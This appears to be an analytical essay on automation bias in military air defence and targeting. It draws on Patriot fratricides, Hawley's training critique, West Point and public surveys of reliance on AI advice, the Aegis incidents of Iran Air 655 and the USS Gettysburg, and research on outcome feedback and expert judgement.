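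This was not clearly automation bias. Skitka's students ignored reliable gauges, whereas the Patriot crew used the independent check it had, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the system's label. The crew had very little other information. The strongest argument that it trusted the system too much is that it fired without waiting, as it had learned to do.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before any engagement, which sounds like the sort of human check critics of autonomous weapons ask for.

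Later, electromagnetic interference produced a track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer at battalion headquarters who oversees the batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system would fire as soon as it had both a hostile track and a ready launcher. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but as the interceptor approached the point where one should have been, it switched on its seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

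This accident doesn't fit neatly under commission or omission, because the director had not yet accepted the machine's advice to fire and was paying attention to the screen. He was trying to keep the decision in his own hands, but the standby arrangement turned his routine order to get ready into an order to fire, and so helped to cause the accident. Human-factors researchers call this a mode error, in which someone does the right thing for a setting that the machine isn't in. It would not show up in an experiment that counts how often people accept wrong advice.

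An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that war, but by then Iraq was no longer firing ballistic missiles at them.

### What eleven engagements establish

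US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so the fratricide rate was 18%. People often quote this figure as if it were a property of the weapon.

Eleven cases are very few. An exact 95% interval runs from the lowest underlying rate that is reasonably compatible with the result to the highest. At the lower limit, $p_L$, two or more mistakes in 11 firings would happen only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, $p_U$, two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

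$$\sum_{k=2}^{11}\binom{11}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{11-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{11}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{11-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are about 2% and 52%, so the record is compatible with a system that hits a friendly aircraft anywhere from once in 40-odd firings to about every second firing. Even this range is valid only if the 11 engagements were independent and alike, and they weren't, because the units changed their procedures between the two accidents.

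The 18% also does not measure how well the crews supervised. Measuring that would require knowing how many wrong labels the system produced and how many the crews caught, and nobody has published either number.

The loss rate also depends on what the losses are divided by. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. A very accurate system can still be dangerous when friendly sorties far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that a system recognises every real missile and mislabels only one friendly sortie in 10,000. It would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had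 launched 900 missiles instead of nine, the same four false alarms would be less than 1% of all alarms.

This system would therefore deserve more trust from a crew in a mass missile attack than from a crew in Iraq in 2003, although the system was the same. The Board makes a similar criticism of Patriot, whose largely automatic protocol and training to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

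### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley thinks that the Army trusted the system naively and did not see that watching a machine fire is a different job from firing it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. But according to Hawley, this information was never included in the crews' training or procedures, so they kept believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

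He also thinks that crews practised the wrong things. The Army taught them to run an air battle through drills with a known sequence of steps, much as it taught them to set up the equipment. The drills made crews fast and confident as long as events followed the sequence. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

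His last complaint is that crews had too little time to become experts. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, estimate that a US officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements about eight months after starting Patriot training, and an enlisted operator after about nine. An Israeli officer needed at least 31 months for the same job, and American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40. Hawley and his colleagues don't claim that either of the longer programmes is the right length, but they cite a rule of thumb that 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, turns a novice into an entry-level expert at a complex job.

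Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew can legally and physically stop the missile, but doesn't know enough to tell when it should. If Hawley is right, the presence of a supervisor doesn't prove human control, which also depends on what the supervisor knows.

The strength of this case depends on how much one relies on Hawley, who wrote or co-wrote most of the public analysis of the crews' training and had been warning the Army since 1992. The British board and the Defense Science Board independently reached compatible conclusions, but both spread the blame more widely. The British board listed training and firing doctrine as one of eight contributory factors. The Defense Science Board put faulty IFF first and poor links between air-defence systems second, and it considered both problems larger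 than Patriot. A better-trained crew might have waited a little longer before firing at the Tornado, but it would still have had no IFF response and only a partial radio link.

### What airlines have and Patriot crews lacked

Airlines surround their automation with several institutions, and Patriot crews were worse off on each of them, though not always by the same amount.

An airline pilot needs a type rating to fly a Boeing 747. This is an endorsement on her licence for that aircraft, which she earns by taking a course and passing a test with an examiner. Patriot crews also had to certify, but *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that experts on the system often called the entry-level certificate a "learners permit". It showed that a crew could cope when things were what they appeared to be. A newly rated airline pilot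 is also a learner, but she sits beside an experienced captain, whereas the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions.

Airline pilots are checked in a simulator at least once a year, and those who fail cannot fly passengers until they pass. Israeli Patriot crews face similar rules, with regular practical exams and automatic removal from alert duty for anyone who fails. US units also had follow-up training, so the bigger problem may have been what crews practised. Hawley and Mares warn that a training scenario is worth little after about three uses, because crews recognise it and start to game it. US crews also broke up quickly, because the Army moves soldiers between posts before they can become proficient.

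Many airlines search data from ordinary flights for problems, such as approaches that were too fast, and so learn from errors that hurt nobody. Hawley describes no routine equivalent for Patriot. The Defense Science Board found that even the fatal incidents often lacked enough data to establish their exact causes.

Confidential reporting serves a similar purpose. Since the 1970s, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before passing on the lessons. Close calls with Patriot circulated as anecdotes after the 1991 war. There were also formal test results on misclassification, so people inside the Army knew about the danger, but they had no reliable way to inform the soldier at the console.

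When an airliner crashes in the United States, an independent agency with no power to punish the crew investigates and publishes its findings. Britain handled the Tornado somewhat similarly. The RAF investigated itself, but *Military aircraft accident summary* explains that the Ministry of Defence then gives Parliament an account that non-specialists can follow. The US Army's reports remained classified, as did the full version of the Defense Science Board's study. An officer who has seen a board recommend a reprimand for a colleague also has a reason to say less next time.

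The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that these institutions explain the difference in safety. Pilots also have an easier job in some ways, because nobody is trying to kill them and they have several independent sources of evidence. And the institutions did not prevent the errors in the experiments. Casner's pilots had an airline's full training system behind them, and most still handled the false airspeed readings badly. Airlines seem to be good at catching an individual's mistake before it kills anyone, or at changing the system after it has happened once, but it is less clear that they make the individual a good monitor.

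### What the Army changed, and what lasted

According to Hawley, the Army responded by accepting that the system could be wrong, adding oversight to engagement decisions, putting incidents like those of 2003 into training, and teaching crews how to query a label.

It also changed the controls. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting, Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised standby arrangement and puts the crew back in the loop by making the operator explicitly consent to an engagement. This is probably the most reliable of the changes, because it does not depend on anyone's skill or memory to keep the system from firing by itself. But it takes time, which a crew may not have under missile attack.

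Training changed much less. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had written largely to fix the problems of 2003. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. An Army evaluation concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software still left out most of the human problems.

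Hawley's team then worked with the Army's air defence school to try a different kind of training, built on repeated practice with an expert coach. The trial went well, and units became able to buy stand-alone training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the coaching, which the team thought mattered most. By 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who was outside Hawley's team, was also reporting that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard delivered.

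In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots. So the restrictions on firing had lasted 14 years, while the effort to build more expert crews had mostly stalled. His account doesn't cover crew training since then.

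### Kuwait, 2026

Air defences shot down friendly aircraft again in the war with Iran. At the start of March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the US Operation Epic Fury. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, quotes US Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences had "mistakenly shot down" the aircraft during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the losses as Kuwaiti friendly fire, as do Congressional Research Service figures reported in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

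The official statement doesn't support adding these three aircraft to the two from 2003. According to that statement, the cause was under investigation. The passage that Ryan quotes doesn't specify which weapon was used, whether an automated system labelled the F-15Es as hostile, or how long anyone had to check. "Air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. The incident confirms that a defender under mixed attack can still shoot down several friendly aircraft at once, but without the missing details it is not evidence about automation or about how well the Kuwaiti crews were trained.

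### If institutions are the problem

People who think the civil findings carry over can accept almost everything in Hawley's account. If weapon crews do worse because of inadequate training and poor feedback, then the psychology is the same in both jobs, and armies can train crews for longer and learn from near misses.

Hawley's own history supports them on the psychology. In 1992 he wrote a paper that applied existing research on people and automation to air defence, and warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Outsiders can't check this, because the 1992 version was never published, and the later one, *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), came out only after the accidents. But if the warrant officer was even roughly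 right, Hawley had used mostly civil research to tell the Army what kind of trouble to expect. Hawley himself says only that his field predicts the kinds of errors very well, and their timing and number very poorly.

It is harder to say whether armies can close the gap. The Israeli programme shows that a military can train Patriot officers for more than three times as long as the US Army did. Hawley also counts nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks among the organisations that stay reliable in dangerous work, and the US Navy reworked training for its Aegis air-defence crews after one shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. So military life does not rule it out. But Hawley adds that several such organisations had to build subcultures that often put them at odds with the larger institution, and the US Army's record after 2003 is not encouraging.

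Hawley's doubts also go beyond institutions. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are so bad at staying alert and stepping in at the right moment. If he is right, longer training would help crews but not make them dependable. The experiments on airline pilots suggest the same. On this view, armies would gain more from measures that keep a wrong label from reaching the crew, or keep the system from acting on it alone, than from longer training. Some of the Defense Science Board's recommendations were of this kind, such as a working IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

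## The view that the findings overstate the risk for trained soldiers

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, are more hopeful about training than Hawley is. They think people's reliance on a machine depends on what they know about such machines and what their organisation teaches them. An army controls much of both, so on this view it can reduce over-reliance through training. They also think the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's good advice, gets too little attention.

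### When suspicion costs more than trust

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. They think this is one reason debates about military AI dwell on automation bias. Firing on a false alarm causes a scandal, while a crew that holds fire because it doubts a true alarm can look merely unlucky. The clause on automation bias in the 2023 Political Declaration doesn't mention the opposite error of distrusting a system that is right.

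In an invented example, two air-defence crews each see 1,000 labels from the same system. The trusting crew overrules 1% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones. The wary crew overrules 10% of the correct labels and 80% of the wrong ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, the trusting crew makes about 45 mistakes and the wary crew makes 105. If the system is right 70% of the time, the trusting crew makes 217 mistakes and the wary crew makes 130. The two crews do equally well when the system is right about 85% of the time.

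So teaching crews to be suspicious helps with a poor system and hurts with a good one. This calculation treats letting a missile through as no worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft. A commander might weigh the two very differently, but there is a trade-off whatever the weights. An army should want calibrated reliance, in which people follow the machine about as often as its accuracy warrants.

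### Nine countries and a silhouette

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to test how reliance on AI varies with knowledge of it. Each person learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by a few visible features, practised five times with feedback, and then judged ten more aircraft under time pressure with the images partly hidden.

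After each judgement, most people received a recommendation from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and people could then keep or change their answer.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how much they know. Novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people who know more about it trust it to a sensible degree.

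The curve shows how often people changed their minds, however, not how often they were misled. Someone who switched from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as someone who switched from right to wrong. Without a benchmark for how often people ought to switch, nobody can say that 25% is too much and 16% about right. The high-scoring end of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest scores were near 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

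Another result supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn measured how often a changed answer was a change for the better. That share rose from around 50% among those who knew least about AI to nearly 70% among those who knew most. Since the advice was right half of the time, blind switching would produce roughly 50%, so people who knew more about AI were to some extent telling good advice from bad. But nobody had trained them, and people who know about AI differ from other people in many ways, so the survey can't show that teaching soldiers about AI would have the same result.

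### The West Point cadets

The 2026 study used the same task with military cadets. In May 2025 an instructor emailed the survey to 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point who were taking a compulsory course in international relations. The 236 who finished it typically took 12 minutes and earned course credit worth 0.1% of the available points. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

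The cadets did the same ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to judge each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to identify the aircraft. In the harder ones, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so they could not always check the AI's advice. The researchers used only the easier rounds to measure automation bias, which they defined as switching to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended.

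The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. News reports have mostly repeated the ratio between the two groups, which is fair, but the percentages are misleadingly low because the denominator includes trials in which the advice was right. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516 trials. About half of those trials, or 258, would have had wrong advice, which makes the rate 7.8%. For the public, the same adjustment gives 143 cases out of about 796, or 18%.

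The figures worth quoting come from the paper's regression, which uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups. It estimates that, on checkable cases, cadets adopted the AI's wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and members of the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%).

### The 45% that isn't aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report that 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's showed algorithm aversion. The published numbers do not support their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. If that conclusion held, it would be a strong reason to worry about distrust.

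The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the AI's advice was correct and the person did not switch to it. This included trials in which the person had already given the correct answer and so had nothing to switch to. For example, a cadet who correctly answered "friendly", received the same advice from the AI and kept his answer was counted as averse to it.

The paper says that the researchers kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, which would solve the problem, but the sample in this table is too large for them to have done so. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44% of the rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. Advice that is right at random half of the time will contradict a two-way choice half of the time, however good the person is at the task. Only about 260 trials would therefore have involved a contradiction, but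 the table reports 516.

Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the real ones, a cadet who always took the AI's advice would still be scored as averse in 0.5 × 77%, or about 38%, of all trials. Most of the 44.4% of trials scored as averse were probably cases where the cadet agreed with the AI.

The real rate of aversion is hard to recover. If about 258 trials had correct advice and the researchers coded 229 of them as aversion, cadets switched to correct advice about 29 times. If their first answers were wrong 23% of the time, as in practice, they had about 59 chances to switch and took about half. The same calculation for the public gives 78 switches in 382 chances, or a fifth, and somewhat more if people did better in the real rounds than in practice. This would mean that the cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice,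 as Kahn and colleagues had predicted, although their own table seemed to contradict them. But the estimate is fragile, because if the cadets had happened to get ten fewer or ten more correct recommendations, their figure would be about a third or two thirds. The researchers could find the real rate by recounting the trials.

### What else differed between the groups

The cadets accepted bad advice less often than the public did. Training may be the reason, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

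| | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Where they came from | One US academy | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background score (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Adopted wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The three-year gap between the surveys spans the arrival of ChatGPT and the AI developments that followed. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person probably hasn't learned much about AI since 2022. The first point is true but does little to answer the objection, because the experiment measured how people treat advice from an AI. A public sample from 2025, after years of seeing chatbots make things up, might also have been warier of that advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that the cadets' higher AI scores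 come partly from greater exposure to AI tools since the first survey.

The practice scores matter more, I suspect, than the dates would suggest on their own.

A score of 52% is about what random guessing would produce on a choice between friend and enemy, so much of the public was guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The public's extra errors may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than too much trust in machines. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of the difference.

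The regression also counts against Horowitz and Kahn's preferred explanation. After controlling for group, it found that people's AI background did not predict whether they adopted wrong advice. So something other than knowledge of AI, as this survey measures it, protected the cadets, perhaps military training, the academy's selective admissions, or the kind of student who answers a voluntary survey. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause. Horowitz is also more cautious than the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), in which he calls the cadets' training "probably not representative of the average military right now".

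### Calibrated or just stubborn

The advice in this experiment was right half of the time, no better than chance, so anyone who can do better than chance should ignore it. A person who never changes his mind would get the best possible score on automation bias, and the design can't distinguish him from a calibrated person unless the researchers also have a sound measure of how often people refuse good advice.

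The one other piece of evidence for this view is that cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of justified confidence, since a soldier ought to trust a tested system more.

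Relying more on an adviser described as tested is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment it wasn't, because the "tested" adviser was wrong exactly as often as the untested one. The cadets were responding to an assurance they couldn't check in ten rounds. Soldiers like these would benefit an army with honest test reports, but they would be easier to mislead than the public if the army kept bad test results from its crews, as Hawley says happened with Patriot.

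### What twelve minutes can't test

The study measures only errors of commission, as its authors acknowledge, because no one in the survey had a chance to act when the adviser gave no advice. It leaves out errors of omission, which instruction about automation bias failed to reduce among Skitka's students.

The error rate may also have been low because each cadet had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. An officer who reviews a list of targets proposed by software sees the machine's answer first and may never form one of his own. If judging first kept the error rate low, an army could adopt that procedure without teaching anyone about AI.

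Nothing depended on the cadets' answers, since they earned credit for finishing whether or not they were right, and no aircraft were at stake. They weren't tired, no aircraft had been designed to fool them, and the exercise was too short to bore them. The adviser was wrong so often that they never had a long run of good advice to make them complacent. The study also leaves the harder rounds out of its measure of automation bias, although the cases a supervisor can't check matter most at a weapon post. The 8.3% is a rate for rested people on cases they could check, and it may be closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the risk.

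### The Navy's way with Aegis

People who hold this view point to the US Navy as evidence that operators can be trained to stay sceptical of automation in service. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army runs Patriot with how the Navy runs Aegis, the radar and missile system on its cruisers and destroyers. The two systems are similar, and Aegis's Auto SM and Auto-Special modes correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

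The Army and the Navy differ in how they use their air defense systems. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode, and its training stresses that they are responsible. A 1991 Navy manual warns that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be malfunctioning and tells crews to get as many other units as possible to look at a contact that doesn't reply. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call the Navy's approach "a bias towards the human".

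The same passage of the manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". So the Navy taught its crews to doubt the equipment but, under pressure, to treat the lack of a correct reply as proof of an enemy. In 2003 a Patriot crew also concluded that the Tornado was an enemy. The comparison also rests on documents and a few accidents, because how often Aegis or Patriot crews catch wrong labels is unknown.

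### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the crew rejected this correct output. They use the case as their main example of harm from algorithm aversion. The official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), gives a different account.

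The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by fighters. A sailor queried the airliner with an IFF device, got a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The code appeared only once. The device doesn't follow an aircraft by itself, and he had left it pointing at the airfield, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

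Another sailor, convinced that an F-14 was coming, began to call out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. His own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without looking at the altitude on his own console. The captain's attention and main display were on the boats, and he had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire.

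Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that the sensor data were accurate, but that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". So the crew misreported or didn't look at a correct altitude, but they didn't reject advice that the plane was an airliner, because Aegis gave none.

The air-warfare officer's testimony comes closest to showing aversion. He said that data meant nothing to him at that point because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable, so he preferred his colleagues to a screen. But the F-14 label began with a sailor who believed a machine's reading too readily, which is closer to an error of commission. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject whatever doesn't fit. This seems the best description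 because it would explain why the same crew believed one machine and ignored another.

The reviewers disagreed about whether any of this decided the outcome. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't. Even without the F-14 label, he wrote, the ship would have kept the aircraft classified as "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the rule for unidentified aircraft mattered more than anyone's trust in Aegis. Both men were judging their own forces, and Crowe put the principal blame on Iran, so neither was neutral.

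The large display that the captain relied on could not show altitude as it changed, so Crowe recommended adding whether a contact was climbing or descending. With that information on the display, the captain would not have depended on two men's reports.

### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking American ships for more than a year.

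The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and its connection to Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out. Nobody had told the sailors on watch that the IFF wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators as describing the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. So when two aircraft appeared without a friendly identification, the crew tagged them "unknown" and then treated them as a threat.

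The crew could have learned of its mistake when an airman's voice came over the radio telling someone to stop shooting at them, but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and they blamed people as well as equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

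This casts serious doubt on the idea that Navy training prevents over-reliance. A Navy manual had warned since 1991 that IFF can fail, yet in 2024 a crew assumed theirs was working. General scepticism is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which instrument to doubt. The West Point survey also could not measure this kind of mistake, because the crew drew a conclusion from a missing signal, and the screen showed no false information that a wary sailor might have questioned.

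Defenders of the Navy's approach can reply that by then the Houthis had tried to attack its ships more than 200 times, and that losing one aircraft in fighting that involved more than 30 warships is a far better record than Patriot's two in 11 engagements. But the two records aren't directly comparable, because the Navy's figure counts attacks and Patriot's counts firings. The Gettysburg also came within a second or so of losing another jet.

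Naval officers told The War Zone that the fault in how IFF worked with Aegis was not limited to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and has started 15 training initiatives. If its crews make fewer such mistakes, it will be hard to tell whether that is because of better training or working equipment.

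## Whether supervisors ever learn if they were right

The Gettysburg's mistake came to light within minutes because the airmen it fired on had radios. People in a house wrongly approved as a target can't contact the officer who approved it, so he may approve hundreds of targets in a campaign without learning which ones were mistakes. Psychologists call information about whether a past decision was right *outcome feedback*. Pilots get a great deal of it and radiologists get some, so the protection that experience gives them may not extend to the officer.

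### When experience teaches

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The two mostly agreed on when to trust it, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting experts' errors and Klein much of his documenting their successes. The expert's surroundings must be regular, so that signs she can observe reliably precede particular outcomes, and she must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

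Klein's fire commanders had reliable signs to go on and learned whether their judgments were right. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had feedback but no reliable signs. He and his colleagues watched officer candidates tackle an obstacle together and felt sure who would lead well. Reports from the officer school showed that their forecasts were barely better than guesses, yet they went on feeling sure about each new group. So confidence is a poor guide to skill, and feedback alone does not help if the signs a person relies on don't predict anything.

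Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), calls a learning environment *kind* when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and *wicked* when it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease, which usually appeared a week or two later. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was probably giving them typhoid himself, and each correct prediction made him more confident in his diagnoses.

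In *Competence in Experts* (1992), James Shanteau concluded that expertise tends to develop where tasks repeat, concern things more than human behaviour, and come with feedback. He listed livestock judges, test pilots and photo interpreters among the professions with good judgement, and parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those with poor judgement. An officer who approves targets has to do some of a photo interpreter's work, such as telling a missile launcher from a water tanker, and some of an intelligence analyst's, such as judging whether the men beside it are fighters. Years in the post might make him good at recognising equipment without improving his judgement of who is a fighter.

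### What pilots and clinicians find out

A pilot who pulls back too hard on the controls sees the nose rise at once. Few jobs give feedback as quick and clear as flying by hand.

Supervising the autopilot gives a pilot less feedback. If she forgets to check that it has levelled off at 4,000 feet, and it has, the flight goes exactly as it would have if she had checked. Thousands of such flights reinforce the habit of not checking. Airlines make up for some of the missing feedback by searching flight data and collecting confidential reports.

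The feedback a radiologist gets depends on her decision. If she recalls a patient, a biopsy shows within days or weeks whether the spot was cancer. If she clears the image, nobody does a biopsy, and she may learn of a missed tumour only when it turns up as an *interval cancer*, one diagnosed between screenings, which in Britain can be up to three years apart. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman says that anaesthetists see the effects of their actions quickly, while radiologists learn little about the disease they fail to detect.

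This can produce *verification bias*, a distorted estimate of accuracy that arises when the test result itself determines which cases anyone checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 women in 1,000 have cancer and a radiologist recalls 8 of them, along with 72 healthy women. The biopsies find 8 cancers. If the hospital counts only biopsies, she has found 8 out of 8. In general, her apparent sensitivity is

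$$\frac{s\,v_+}{s\,v_+ + (1-s)\,v_-}$$

where $s$ is the share of cancers she really catches, $v_+$ is the share of those catches that someone confirms, and $v_-$ is the share of her misses that someone later traces back to her. With $s = 0.8$, $v_+ = 1$ and $v_- = 0$, she appears to catch 100%. If half of her misses come back to her, the figure falls to 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, which is still too high.

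Medicine has ways to reduce this bias. Screening programmes match their records against cancer registries and re-examine the old images. *Polyp Miss Rate Determined by Tandem Colonoscopy* (van Rijn and colleagues, 2006) pooled six studies in which a doctor examined the same patient twice in a row, and found that the first examination had missed 22% of polyps, most of them small. Patients don't get a second examination in ordinary practice, but doctors can find out their adenoma detection rate. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley and colleagues, 2014) found that each extra percentage point went with a 3% lower risk that the patient later developed cancer. A doctor with a low rate therefore knows that she is missing growths, but not in which patients.

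Even a biopsy doesn't always settle a diagnosis. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells to count. A "correct" answer means agreement with a professional standard that nobody has fully written down. Still, someone looks at the cells, and a second specialist can look at the same slide.

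Medicine is thus a mixed case, and Shanteau put physicians on both of his lists. Experience gave the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment some protection against wrong suggestions. The study didn't test why, but years of seeing biopsy results are a plausible reason. An officer who spent ten years giving approvals but seldom learned the results might have gained much less protection.

### What a strike leaves to see

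After a strike, analysts carry out a *battle damage assessment*, usually from aerial video or satellite images. US doctrine calls for them to judge the physical damage, then whether the target can still do its job, then the effect on the larger system it belonged to. A strike that destroys a building can be rated a success on all three, regardless of who was inside. Doctrine calls for a separate assessment of harm to civilians, but overhead cameras can't show people inside a building before or after it collapses.

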